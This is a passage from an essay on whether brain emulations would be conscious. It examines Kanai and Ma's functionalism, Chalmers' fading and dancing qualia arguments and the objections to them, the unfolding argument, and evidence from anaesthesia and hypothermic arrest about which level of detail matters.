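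The ordering does not show which theory is right. Chandaria and colleagues also built a statistical model that weighs the levels. When they applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on their assumptions.

### What a program would have to realise

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (June 2026), Kanai and Ma defend the possibility of conscious emulations by saying more exactly what an algorithm has to include. They hold that consciousness, if it is computational, depends on computation that belongs to the system's own physical workings. Kanai also co-authored the 2020 paper on information closure.

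Kanai and Ma want to avoid an old problem for functionalism. With a clever enough code, an observer can match the changing states of almost anything, even a rock, to the steps of almost any program. If such a match were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious. So they require the states to be real distinctions in the system, which affect how it responds to disturbance, and to form a closed level even under disturbance.

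A machine M then realises the organisation of a brain B if

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), a′, ω′)

Here s is a coarse state of the brain, ω is the input that follows, and a is an intervention, such as stimulating or silencing a cell. The function Δ gives the next state, and h pairs each state of the brain with one state of the machine. The machine's matching intervention and input are a′ and ω′. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's condition that F = f up to relabelling, but it adds that the match must hold under interventions inside the system and that the machine's states must be its own. Kanai and Ma also require that any internal measurement on the brain have a counterpart in the machine.

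They illustrate this with a system that has two binary variables, x and y, an input u and the output x:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, the output runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Now compare three machines that all produce the right outputs:

- Two memory registers update each other according to the rules. Holding the y register at 0 from the start keeps the output at 0 for good, just as it would in the original.
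- A one-way circuit has a separate part for each variable at each moment. No single part plays the role of y, so holding y at 0 for a hundred steps means interfering with a hundred parts.
- A table lists the output for every possible input history. It contains nothing that corresponds to y at all.

Only the registers realise the system in Kanai and Ma's sense. They can be ordinary memory cells on a silicon chip, so this criterion does not rule out digital hardware in principle. But how the emulation is programmed could matter. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation regenerated its connections whenever it needed them, so it had no stored part representing a particular synapse that an experimenter could hold fixed. On this criterion, a program that stores each synapse has a better claim to realise the brain's organisation than one that recalculates them, even if both produce identical spikes.

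Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a machine that realises the brain's organisation has the same consciousness-relevant properties. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the assumption and the definition. The result is still useful because anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious must name what it lacks. The critic can name metabolism, fields or quantum states, if they can explain why these are needed.

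The argument also has a version for approximate matches, because exact matches are unrealistic for brains. This version assumes that a small difference in organisation produces at most a proportionally small difference in experience. That assumption fails if consciousness switches on abruptly at some threshold, because two nearly identical systems could fall on opposite sides of it. The formal argument also covers only deterministic systems with a finite number of states that change in discrete steps, whereas a brain is noisy and continuous.

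### The dispute over exclusion

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself, but disagree about how to find it. IIT's supporters treat a computer's hardware components as the units to assess. Kanai and Ma reply that this too is an outsider's choice. The system's own organisation might be clearer in combinations of components, such as the scattered memory cells that together hold one simulated neuron.

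IIT's answer is that a unit can be large but must be irreducible in its own right. Otherwise, according to *IIT 4.0*, a theorist could "make something out of nothing". Memory cells that never act on one another directly would probably fail this test, so the dispute is partly about whether a unit must be physically integrated or only behave as one thing.

Kanai and Ma also disagree with IIT about how many grains can be conscious. Suppose a computer's circuits had a φ of 5 at the grain of transistors and 3 at the grain of simulated neurons. IIT's exclusion postulate would allow consciousness only at the transistor grain, where φ is higher. Kanai and Ma leave open that both grains could support experience, so a higher φ in the circuits would not rule out consciousness in the simulated brain. They do not claim to have refuted exclusion, only that the conclusion about emulations depends on it.

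A drawback of dropping the exclusion rule is that a living brain might then also have more than one experience at once, such as one at the grain of neurons and another at the grain of cell groups. IIT's supporters can reasonably say that exclusion explains why each of us seems to have a single, definite experience. But if a person had a second experience that didn't affect what they said, they would still report having only one.

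Without exclusion, Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing a grain. They call this the grain-selection problem and note that their theorem holds for any grain once someone has fixed it. But a person choosing a level of emulation doesn't know which grain to use. For example, the odd-or-even copy of the box with the running total realises the box's organisation at one closed grain but not at another. The theorem implies that the copy shares whatever depends on the first grain, but we can't use it to determine whether consciousness does.

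### What each theory implies for an emulation

Few of these theorists wrote with the roadmap in mind, so most of the levels below are inferences from their claims. The levels concern only whether a copy would be conscious, and a copy with one person's memories might need more detail. In this section, "ordinary computer" means a digital machine that keeps its program and data in memory and moves them to a processor.

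| Theory | Lowest level required | Would a perfect copy at that level, on an ordinary computer, be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | 2 or 3 | Yes on the computational reading, probably no on the physical one |
| Higher-order | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Recurrent processing | 3 or 4, with feedback | Yes on the computational reading, probably no on the physical one |
| Information closure | Any level that is closed and carries information about the environment | Probably yes |
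| Integrated information | The grain with the highest φ, which nobody knows | Almost certainly no |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism | A closed grain of the brain's own dynamics, not yet identified | Yes, if the running machine realises that organisation itself |
| Dendritic mechanisms | 5, with at least two compartments per neuron | Yes if only the interaction between branches matters, no if the physical mechanism does |
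| Milinkovic and Aru | No single level is enough | No |
| Seth | Perhaps 6, with a body | No on the strong version; on the weak one, only if a computer could achieve the same self-regulation |
| Block's meat hypothesis | Perhaps 6, though he does not name the mechanism | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | 5, with the fluid between cells | Probably no |
| Electromagnetic fields | 5, or 4 with a formula for the field | No |
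| Lane | 8 or 9 | No on the strong reading |
| Quantum states in microtubules | 11 | No, though a quantum computer might qualify |

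## The neuron-replacement argument and its condition on detail

More than half of these theories imply that a copy on an ordinary computer would have no experience, however detailed it was. The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument against such views that does not require knowing which theory is right. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and asks what would happen to the person's experience.

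Chalmers is defending what he calls the principle of organisational invariance. A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each state and output depends on earlier states and inputs. It does not include what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition is needed because a sleeping twin might share your organisation but not your experiences. Functional isomorphism is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, in which F = f up to relabelling.

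According to the principle, functional isomorphs have the same experiences, provided the organisation they share is fine enough. Chalmers means this as a law of nature and accepts that an unconscious isomorph may still be logically possible.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The first argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person and yet have no experience.
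2. Between the person and Robot there is a series of systems, each with one more neuron replaced than the last. Each chip has the same input-output behaviour as the neuron it replaces, so the organisation never changes.
3. Because the organisation never changes, what the person says and judges about their experience doesn't change either.
4. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish in a single step or fade gradually.
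5. It is implausible that replacing one neuron could abolish a rich experience.
6. It is implausible that experience could fade while a rational person went on judging it to be as vivid as ever.

The supposition in step 1 is therefore probably false.

Chalmers supports step 5 by saying that no known fundamental law contains a jump of this sort, and that any particular point at which it happened, such as 25 or 50 percent silicon, would be arbitrary. If replacing one neuron caused the jump, experimenters could replace that neuron piece by piece, and replacing a few molecules would then make the difference between a rich experience and none.

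For step 6, he describes Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe says the uniforms are bright red and his head is throbbing, but he experiences only pale pink and a faint twinge. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but then their judgement and behaviour change too. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

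Searle suggested that the person might instead realise with horror that they were going blind while their voice carried on calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief would have to correspond to something happening in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, so nothing in them could correspond to the horror. This reply depends on the chips matching the neurons in every way that affects thought.

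### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a silicon isomorph that sees blue where the person sees red. The intermediate systems could see intermediate colours, and none would be badly wrong about how vivid or varied its experience was.

The second argument therefore divides the replacement into ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. If red and blue are 50 just-noticeable differences apart, at least one step must change the colour by five or more. Surgeons install the chips for that step beside the neurons to be replaced, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch should noticeably change the person's experience of an apple they are looking straight at. But the organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

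Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. A person's experience could change from one shade to another fewer than ten just-noticeable differences away without any single step being noticeable. Replacing more of the brain at each step would reduce this gap, but if a step replaced half the brain, someone could say that it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument also doesn't cover experiences the person is not attending to, or isomorphs that run much faster or slower than a brain.

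In 1995 Chalmers considered this the stronger argument. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers has since come to prefer the first.

### From chips to an ordinary computer

Chalmers extends the argument from a brain made of chips to a program by imagining tiny people who do the neurons' jobs. They gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does everything, much as an ordinary computer runs an emulation. He concludes that the whole system would still have the original brain's experiences, though the person inside it would not.

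Supporters of IIT could accept chips that act on one another as neurons do and still reject this last stage, because written records don't act on one another directly. They would then have to accept that experience disappears as the workers merge, even though the system's judgements about its experience stay the same.

### The condition on detail

A brain has a functional organisation at many levels. At a very coarse level, it might be just two interacting hemispheres. Chalmers therefore requires a level "fine enough to determine the behavioral capacities and dispositions" of the system. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser level might be too.

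Step 2 assumes that the brain has parts that can be swapped. Everything a part does to the rest of the brain must pass through inputs and outputs that the chip can reproduce. The part must also have a summary state z that is enough to predict what it does:

z(t+1) = F(z(t), I(t))

o(t) = g(z(t))

Here I is the part's input and o is its output. The chip can store z and ignore the finer detail only if that detail makes no further difference to o or to the next z. This condition is closure applied to one part of the brain, and the description of the chip in the replacement argument includes it.

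The argument therefore depends on scale separation and gives no evidence for it. If no summary coarser than individual molecules worked, a replacement would have to reproduce the neuron's molecular dynamics. The principle could still be true, but it would not apply to a copy at levels 4 to 6. Chalmers accepts a similar point, that silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle if silicon could not do a neuron's job.

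The condition is also ambiguous in two ways. First, a very crude organisation can be enough to fix behaviour. In the box that keeps a running total, whether the total is odd or even fixes everything the lamp will ever do. Similarly, an enormous table of responses to every possible history of inputs would fix all of a person's behaviour. But step 3 relies on preserving the processes that produce the person's judgements, and the table has none of these. The replacement argument therefore supports the principle only for copies that keep those processes.

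Second, it is unclear which dispositions count. In the earlier example of degeneracy, copy P matched the original neuron at every firing rate but responded differently to a drug. A chip like copy P would be detailed enough if only drug-free behaviour counts, but not if the person's behaviour on the drug counts too.

### A chip that copies only the spikes

Suppose that 100 cells release a neuropeptide that drifts to neuron C, which has no synapse with any of them. C is the neuron from the earlier modulator example. Its input takes it towards −60 millivolts, so it fires only if its threshold is below −60. Each cell lowers the threshold by 0.06 millivolts, and together they lower it from −55 to −61. Surgeons replace these cells with chips that reproduce every spike but release no peptide.

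| Cells replaced | C's threshold (millivolts) | C's spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −61.00 | 43 |
| 1 | −60.94 | 42 |
| 10 | −60.40 | 31 |
| 16 | −60.04 | 18 |
| 17 | −59.98 | 0 |

If C helps to make the person feel hungry, the person may stop saying they are hungry. Step 2 fails because the chip doesn't produce the peptide, which is one of the cell's outputs. Step 3 then fails too, since the person's judgements can change. Their experience may also change, but the argument doesn't rule out experience and function changing together, as they do when someone falls asleep.

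Testing one chip at a time might not reveal the problem. The first replacement slows C by about one spike a second, which a tester could easily mistake for noise. But every chip causes an error in the same direction, and C is silent by the seventeenth replacement.

A better chip can restore step 2. The chips Chalmers describes have chemical as well as electrical outputs, so a chip that copies only spikes does not meet his specification. The better chip would carry a supply of the peptide and release it at the right times. If the amount released depends on how much peptide the cell has left, the chip must track that too, since two cells with identical recent spikes could have different amounts left. If the amount released also depends on which genes are active, z needs more variables.

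Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, Chalmers swaps the chemical link between them for a digital one. This works for a synapse, which joins two particular cells. But a peptide can reach many cells, some of which may still be biological, so the chips would have to keep releasing it until no living cell responded to it. A complete emulation could represent the peptide by storing a number for each region.

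### Can a neuron's job be separated from its chemistry?

The chip might need more and more repairs until it was nearly a neuron. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the functions of brain cells severely limit what could replace them, because the brain's signalling and metabolism evolved together. For example, cells use ATP to carry energy, but neurons and glia also use it as a signal.

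Cao counts a neuron's changes to itself as part of its output, because they alter how it responds later. She adds that the relevant unit may sometimes be a single dendrite, which can release transmitter locally without affecting the cell body. A replacement would need to do all this fast enough to keep up with the rest of the brain. Simulating less than a millisecond of interaction between two proteins already takes a great deal of computation, so she thinks some replacements may be physically impossible in the time and space available. Mogensen also cites Godfrey-Smith for the view that the laws of nature may allow only materials like neurons to have the organisation that consciousness needs.

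This objection counts against step 2 but not against the principle of organisational invariance. Cao says that her discussion of neuron replacement is compatible with the principle, because it does not imply that anything other than a brain can have a brain's organisation.

The best reply is that an emulation has an easier task than a chip in a living brain. It only has to calculate the effects of ATP or nitric oxide on everything else it represents, not make the molecules. But this works only if a summary of the chemistry is enough, which is an empirical question about closure.

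Chalmers also says that practical obstacles to replacing neurons, such as a lack of room for the chips, would not undermine the principle. That is reasonable for a law about all possible isomorphs, but it doesn't help an engineer determine whether a particular program is an isomorph.

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues against optimism about emulation. He points out that drugs can cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations without changing the brain's wiring, and concludes that a connectome is not enough. Its defenders must either accept that consciousness depends on biology or become "subneural functionalists", who think that the organisation that matters lies below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. The second option could require so much data that emulation would no longer be a promising route to superintelligence or immortality.

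Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, answers that two of the paper's three main claims are true but long known, and that the third is false. Sandberg and Bostrom had not planned to rely on wiring alone. The choice is also not forced, because a modeller would need to go far below the neuron only if concentrations of these chemicals were not enough. Finer detail does not conflict with non-organicism, contrary to Mandelbaum's claim, because it requires more data about the parts but no more understanding of the whole.

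He also argues that desires may require feelings, in which case an upload without consciousness might have no motivation to do anything. But a copy that did nothing would not behave like the original, so it would not be a functional isomorph, and its makers would notice that something was missing. This argument gives no reason to expect a copy that behaves exactly like the original but feels nothing.

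### Block's objection to the judgement premise

Block suggests that consciousness may require electrochemical signalling. The replacement series removes this signalling, starting with the second chip, when a digital link replaces a synapse. Since the organisation stays the same, Block needs a reason to reject step 5 or step 6.

According to Mogensen, Block replies to step 6 that Joe can be described as malfunctioning, since the processes he uses to examine his own experience produce wrong answers. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because he is functionally identical to a healthy person. That assumes that health depends only on functional organisation, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

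Block makes a reasonable point about the evidence that rational people judge their own experience fairly accurately. All of it comes from people with ordinary brains, so it may not apply to someone whose brain is half silicon.

The best reply appeals to changes that already happen in ordinary brains, where molecules move about and get replaced while neurons go on doing the same job. If details that make no functional difference could alter experience, Chalmers says, our own experience of colour might be changing now without our noticing. Block could answer that these changes leave electrochemical signalling intact, but he would still have to explain why that signalling matters so much to experience when losing it makes no difference to anything a person can think or say.

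Block also cites experiments in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. As Mandelbaum describes them, people can report only three or four letters, but these can come from whichever row a cue indicates after the letters disappear. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve. Other researchers dispute this, but even if he is right, the result is less strange than Joe's case. People who say they saw a full grid would be correct, though unable to name every letter, whereas Joe would be wrong about nearly everything he felt.

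### Mogensen's way between fading and vanishing

Mogensen looks for a third possibility besides fading and sudden disappearance. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only a brain can have it. "Brain" is a vague word, and there is no exact percentage of silicon at which something stops being one. If the reasonable cut-offs are spread evenly from 40 to 60 percent, then at 45 percent silicon the system is still a brain by three quarters of them. It is therefore three-quarters true that Joe has the original experience, and not at all true that he has a paler one.

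On this account, no conscious being is wrong about its experience. We also cannot truly say of any particular replacement that it ended the experience, although under every acceptable way of making "brain" precise, some replacement did.

For readers who find this last point too much like sudden disappearance, Mogensen compares experience to handwriting. If someone repeatedly copies a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until there is no sentence on the page, but the socks it describes never become paler. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience could degrade without making the experience any duller.

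The weakness appears when surgeons begin by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. If the rest of the brain could sustain experiences on its own, Joe would hear and feel normally but have no visual experience, while insisting that he could see. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. But if the visual neurons make up less than 40 percent of the brain, his account implies that Joe still sees normally, with silicon doing all the visual processing. A biological theorist would then have to explain why silicon can support visual experience in a mostly biological brain but can't support any experience in a fully silicon one.

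Mogensen says he goes back and forth on whether to believe this holism, and claims only to have exposed weaknesses in the argument. His objection is about what the copy is made of, so adding detail to an emulation would not answer it.

### What the argument implies about levels

If a copy keeps everything relevant to the original's behaviour, including the processes by which the person judges their own experience, it would probably have the same experience. Anyone who denies this must accept one of the unwelcome consequences above. But the argument can't show which copies meet this condition. If a network of point neurons with added chemistry met it, accurate models at levels 5 and 6 would meet it too, and the argument would apply equally to all three.

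The neuron-replacement argument also can't show that a coarser copy would have no experience. People who take a strong sedative behave differently from usual but are often still conscious. Similarly, a copy too coarse to behave like the original might have experiences of its own.

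## What evidence could show which level matters for consciousness

If copies of one person emulated at different levels of detail all behave exactly as the original would, asking them whether they are conscious cannot show which level matters. Copies at levels 5 and 6, for example, would both say yes because the original would have, whether or not they are conscious.

Bayes' rule makes the problem exact. Let C be the hypothesis that a copy is conscious, and R its report that it is. Then

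P(C | R) = P(R | C) P(C) / [P(R | C) P(C) + P(R | not C) P(not C)]

If the copy behaves exactly like the original person, it will report being conscious whether or not it is. The probability of the report is therefore 1 in both cases, so a prior probability of 0.5 that the copy is conscious stays at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. More reports would not change this, and neither would any other behavior that the match guarantees, such as wincing or writing poems about grief.

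A copy's reports about its experience carry some information about whether it is conscious when it is uncertain whether the copy is faithful. Suppose a new copy has a 0.2 chance of being faithful. Faithful copies are conscious with probability 0.5 and poor ones with probability 0.3. Faithful copies always talk convincingly about their experience, and poor ones do so one time in ten, whether or not they are conscious. Before the copy speaks, the probability that it is conscious is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. After a convincing report, the probability that it is faithful rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71, and the probability that it is conscious rises to about 0.44. Further tests of faithfulness can raise this to at most 0.5, the probability assumed for faithful copies.

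A copy that behaves differently from the original doesn't help much either. The difference may mean that the emulated level depends on finer details the copy leaves out, or only that its makers set a parameter wrongly, but neither shows that the copy feels nothing.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this difficulty to argue against "causal structure" theories, which hold that a system is conscious because of how its parts act on one another. Integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory are the main examples, since both require feedback.

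A network with feedback can be "unfolded" into one without it. The designer passes the state of each element along a chain of extra elements, one for each past moment, so that later elements can use past states without any signal going backwards. IIT's supporters had already published such a pair in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which compares an integrated system with a one-way network that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps. According to IIT, only the integrated system is conscious.

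Doerig and colleagues argue from four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they interpret using people's reports.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a one-way system with the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

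If supporters of a causal structure theory accept that the one-way twin is conscious, the theory is false. If they deny it, only the theory itself supports their claim, so the theory is outside science. Doerig and colleagues say the argument still applies when researchers stimulate the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses, because the stimulation is just another input.

*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that comes even closer to brain emulation, replacing the one-way network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a real brain. The robot would pass every test the person passes, so an experimenter would have no reason to call one conscious and the other not.

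Critics have attacked several of the premises, including the second. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that unfolding a network the size of a human brain, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take "supra-astronomical resources". The unfolded twin also tends to diverge from the original when someone interferes with its parts, and it can't repair itself. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will meet an unfolded brain, but they don't resolve the problem for emulations, which people intend to build.

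Usher and colleagues think the argument would also rule out functionalism, which holds that mental states depend on the algorithm that produces behaviour. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. An extreme case is Ned Block's example of a robot that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. If identical behaviour makes it unscientific to say that feedback matters, it is equally unscientific to say that the algorithm matters. That would leave only behaviourism, which few people in the field want.

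The fourth premise is the weakest. Researchers already use bodily signs in place of reports. In some experiments, they first establish that a certain eye movement accompanies a reported change in what a person sees, and then use the eye movement instead. They could use brain activity in the same way once they had tied it to reports in many people. This answers the objection that causal structure theories are untestable in humans. It helps much less with an emulation, because a sign that works in brains may not work in a computer.

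Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that IIT makes consciousness a by-product with no effects. They argue that if an unconscious twin would say the same things, nobody's reports of experience can be trusted, including the ones that inspired IIT's axioms. A supporter of IIT could answer that integrated structure causes the reports in a human brain but not in the twin, so only the human's reports are good evidence of experience. But this assumes that the difference in cause makes a difference to experience.

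### Predictions and inferences

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the problem and attribute it to the way scientists test theories. Scientists use a theory to predict an experience from data about a system's insides, such as a brain scan. They then infer the experience from other data, usually a report. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the theory has failed, provided the inference was right.

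Suppose that someone can change a system's internal data without changing its reports. For example, a theory might hold that consciousness requires ion channels, which are present in a level 5 copy of a person but not in a level 4 copy that gives the same reports. The experimenter infers the same experience in both copies, but the theory predicts experience only in the level 5 copy, so the prediction and the inference must conflict for at least one of them. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if predictions and inferences are independent in this way, and the theory makes at least two different predictions, then either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false.

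At the other extreme, no experiment could count against a theory that defines consciousness as whatever a system can report, because its predictions can never disagree with the reports. Kleiner and Hoel think a good theory has to fall between these extremes, but they know of no theory or method of testing that does.

A physicist can measure the motion of a gas's molecules, predict the temperature, and check the prediction with a thermometer, because the two quantities can be measured separately. Consciousness doesn't allow this check, because brain scans and people's reports both come from the physical system, and no instrument measures experience separately.

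The first half of their result depends on how far we trust the substitute's reports. Someone who trusts only human reports can say that experiments on the level 4 copy never tested the theory. Kleiner and Hoel reject this restriction because it implies that animal behaviour is no evidence about consciousness. But trust can come in degrees. A monkey's brain shares with a human brain nearly every feature that a theory of consciousness might mention, so the monkey's behaviour deserves considerable weight. How much weight an emulation's behaviour deserves depends on which similarities matter, which the tests were supposed to determine.

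*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the result to functionalist theories. Anything a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory treats a brain's program as conscious and the shortest equivalent as unconscious, substituting one for the other contradicts the theory. If the theory always treats the two alike, then only the inputs and outputs matter, and the theory is trivial.

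Hoel tries to avoid this problem by tying consciousness to continual learning. His main target is language models, which don't keep learning after release, but the proposal would also rule out consciousness in an emulation with frozen synapses. People with severe amnesia seem fully conscious, so the proposal must rely on a kind of learning that they retain. A table listing a person's response to every possible lifetime of inputs would also seem to reproduce the effects of learning, so Hoel has to explain why such a table is not a fair substitute.

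Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories of consciousness on people first, using brain activity, behaviour and first-person experience together. We have the best reason to trust reports from people, and researchers can vary one level of a living brain's organisation while observing another.

### The screening-off design

Let M be some fine-level factor in a brain, such as which receptors a drug has blocked. Let N be the pattern of network activity, and E the person's experience. N screens off M if, once we know N, learning M tells us nothing more about E:

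P(E | N, M) = P(E | N)

To find out, an experimenter needs one comparison in which M changes while N stays the same, and another in which N changes while M stays the same.

| Change M, hold N fixed | Change N, hold M fixed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Experience stays the same | Experience changes | N screens off M, and a model of N can leave M out |
| Experience changes | Experience stays the same | M matters, and N only accompanies it |
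| Experience changes | Experience changes | Both matter, so a model needs both |
| Experience stays the same | Experience stays the same | Neither matters, or the measure of experience is too crude |

A result in the first row would apply only to the factor the experimenter varied. Blocking one receptor, for example, leaves thousands of other molecules unchanged.

The first comparison also has a limit. If the experimenter held every spike in the brain fixed, the muscles of the person's mouth and hands would receive the same signals as before, so the person would say the same things whatever had happened to their experience. The design can still show that a coarse description of the network, such as the average activity of each region, leaves out something that matters. But it cannot show that chemistry matters to experience when every spike stays the same, which is what a strict biological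 theory claims.

### Anaesthetics

General anaesthetics, which differ in their molecular targets, come closest to supplying both comparisons. Propofol strengthens inhibition by acting on GABA-A receptors, while ketamine's anaesthetic effect comes mainly from blocking NMDA receptors. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* lists several other channels that propofol affects, including two kinds of calcium and potassium channel, and notes that the known mechanisms do not fully explain how either drug alters consciousness.

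If very different drugs produce the same change in the network, the network is a good candidate for the level that matters. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*. They used functional MRI brain scans from 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice, awake and under various anaesthetics, including propofol, sevoflurane, ketamine and halothane. For each pair of brain regions, they calculated how much the pair's joint past predicts about its future, beyond what each region's past predicts about its own. They averaged this "integrated information" over all pairs. This average is much simpler than IIT's Φ, and using it doesn't require accepting IIT.

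Integrated information fell in all four species and under every drug regime except one, a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. It rose again when the human volunteers recovered.

This resembles the first comparison but doesn't quite match it, because the drugs changed the molecules and the network together. The network reached a similar state by different routes, though an average over pairs of regions could hide large differences between drugs.

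Ketamine raises a further doubt, because people often have vivid dreams under it. *Esketamine Preserves Network Connectivity and Promotes Recovery in Consciousness Disorders* found that, in patients with disorders of consciousness, esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, kept brain activity more complex and better connected than propofol did. If a macaque under ketamine was dreaming while its integrated information was low, the measure tracks contact with the outside world better than it tracks experience. Luppi and colleagues are careful to describe the state they induced as disconnection from the environment.

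The second comparison requires changing the network while the drug stays in place. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that did this. The researchers gave macaques propofol and recorded from several areas of the cortex. Neurons that had fired 6 to 8 times a second slowed to less than once a second during the first, fast infusion, then fired once or twice a second at the maintenance dose. In 22 sessions with two of the monkeys, the researchers stimulated the central thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, for 28.5 seconds at a time while the propofol infusion continued. The monkeys woke, and the electrical signs of unconsciousness reversed.

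Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022) report the same kind of result in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*. Arousal switched on and off with the current, and stimulating a nearby part of the thalamus did not have this effect. Luppi and colleagues found that integrated information also recovered when the stimulation woke the animals. Chemical stimulation can also restore arousal, at least in rodents. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* reports that a drug applied to the prefrontal cortex woke rats from sevoflurane anesthesia, and that silencing the area delayed their recovery.

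Together these results make it unlikely that anaesthetics remove consciousness through a molecular effect that bypasses network activity. Supporters of the microtubule theory, for instance, suggest that anaesthetics work by disturbing quantum states inside neurons. But the propofol was presumably still reaching the microtubules when the monkeys opened their eyes. Supporters could reply that the stimulation overcame the disturbance, though they would need to explain how.

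The evidence has two weaknesses. Stimulating the thalamus makes neurons all over the cortex release transmitters, so the experimenters held the drug fixed but not the rest of the brain's chemistry. They also judged wakefulness by signs such as open eyes and movement. A monkey can't describe what it felt, so the inference that it had experiences relies on its similarity to us.

The anaesthetic experiments support modelling a drug in an emulation as a change to the settings of a network model. They don't show how detailed that model has to be, because scans and firing rates are too coarse to distinguish level 4 from level 5.

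### When the brain's electrical activity stops

Surgeons who repair the aorta sometimes have to stop blood flow to the brain. They cool the patient first, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. This procedure, called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, provides an unusually clear test of whether a mind depends on continuous brain activity.

In 2001, Stecker and colleagues published brain-wave recordings from 109 patients during cooling. The normal rhythms gave way to repeated isolated waves at about 30°C, then to bursts separated by silence at about 24°C. The recordings went flat at about 18°C on average, though this temperature varied by several degrees between patients. In 2007, Gega and colleagues reported on 394 patients whose circulation had stopped, usually for about half an hour. Most recovered without a stroke. Percy and colleagues later studied patients with mentally demanding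 jobs and found that they had kept their abilities.

People wake from this operation with their memories, skills and personality, so these must be stored in something that lasts through the silence. That counts strongly against the idea that a copy must carry over the exact pattern of activity at the moment of the scan to be the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom had already thought it very unlikely that this was necessary.

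The operation stops the brain's activity but leaves nearly everything else in place, so it doesn't test whether the wiring alone is enough. Cold slows chemical reactions, which protects the brain's molecules. Receptors stay in their synapses, proteins mostly keep their shapes and phosphate groups, and genes that were switched on can carry on where they left off. The results are therefore as compatible with storage in protein complexes at levels 8 and 9 as with storage in wiring.

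The results also don't favour one theory of consciousness over another. The patients are under general anaesthesia, so nobody expects experience during the arrest, and on every theory it should return once the activity does. Flat recordings don't prove complete silence either, because scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of very many cells and would miss a few stray spikes. The studies followed patients who needed the surgery anyway and could not assign anyone to it at random. This matters little for the main finding, because a single person who woke with their memories after complete silence would be enough to show that memories can survive it.

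### Prostheses and the chip test

A more direct approach is the "chip test", which the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed in 2019. Surgeons would replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, and the patient would look inward and say whether any of their experience was missing. If it was, that kind of chip probably can't support consciousness.

The test is a practical version of Chalmers' replacement series and has the same problem. A chip that does everything the tissue did will leave the patient's introspection unchanged, so the patient will report no loss whether or not there is one. If the chip does less than the tissue did, the patient may report a loss, but the missing function could explain it regardless of the chip's material. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) raised a related "audience problem", which is that anyone worried enough about silicon to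 want the test should also doubt the report of a patient whose brain is now partly silicon.

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has suggested connecting an artificial hemisphere to a biological one to see whether the person experiences both halves of the visual field together. One advantage is that the biological hemisphere can report what the person experiences. But the artificial hemisphere affects the biological one only through the signals it sends. If those signals are the ones a real hemisphere would have sent, the biological hemisphere will respond as it always did, whether or not the artificial one is conscious.

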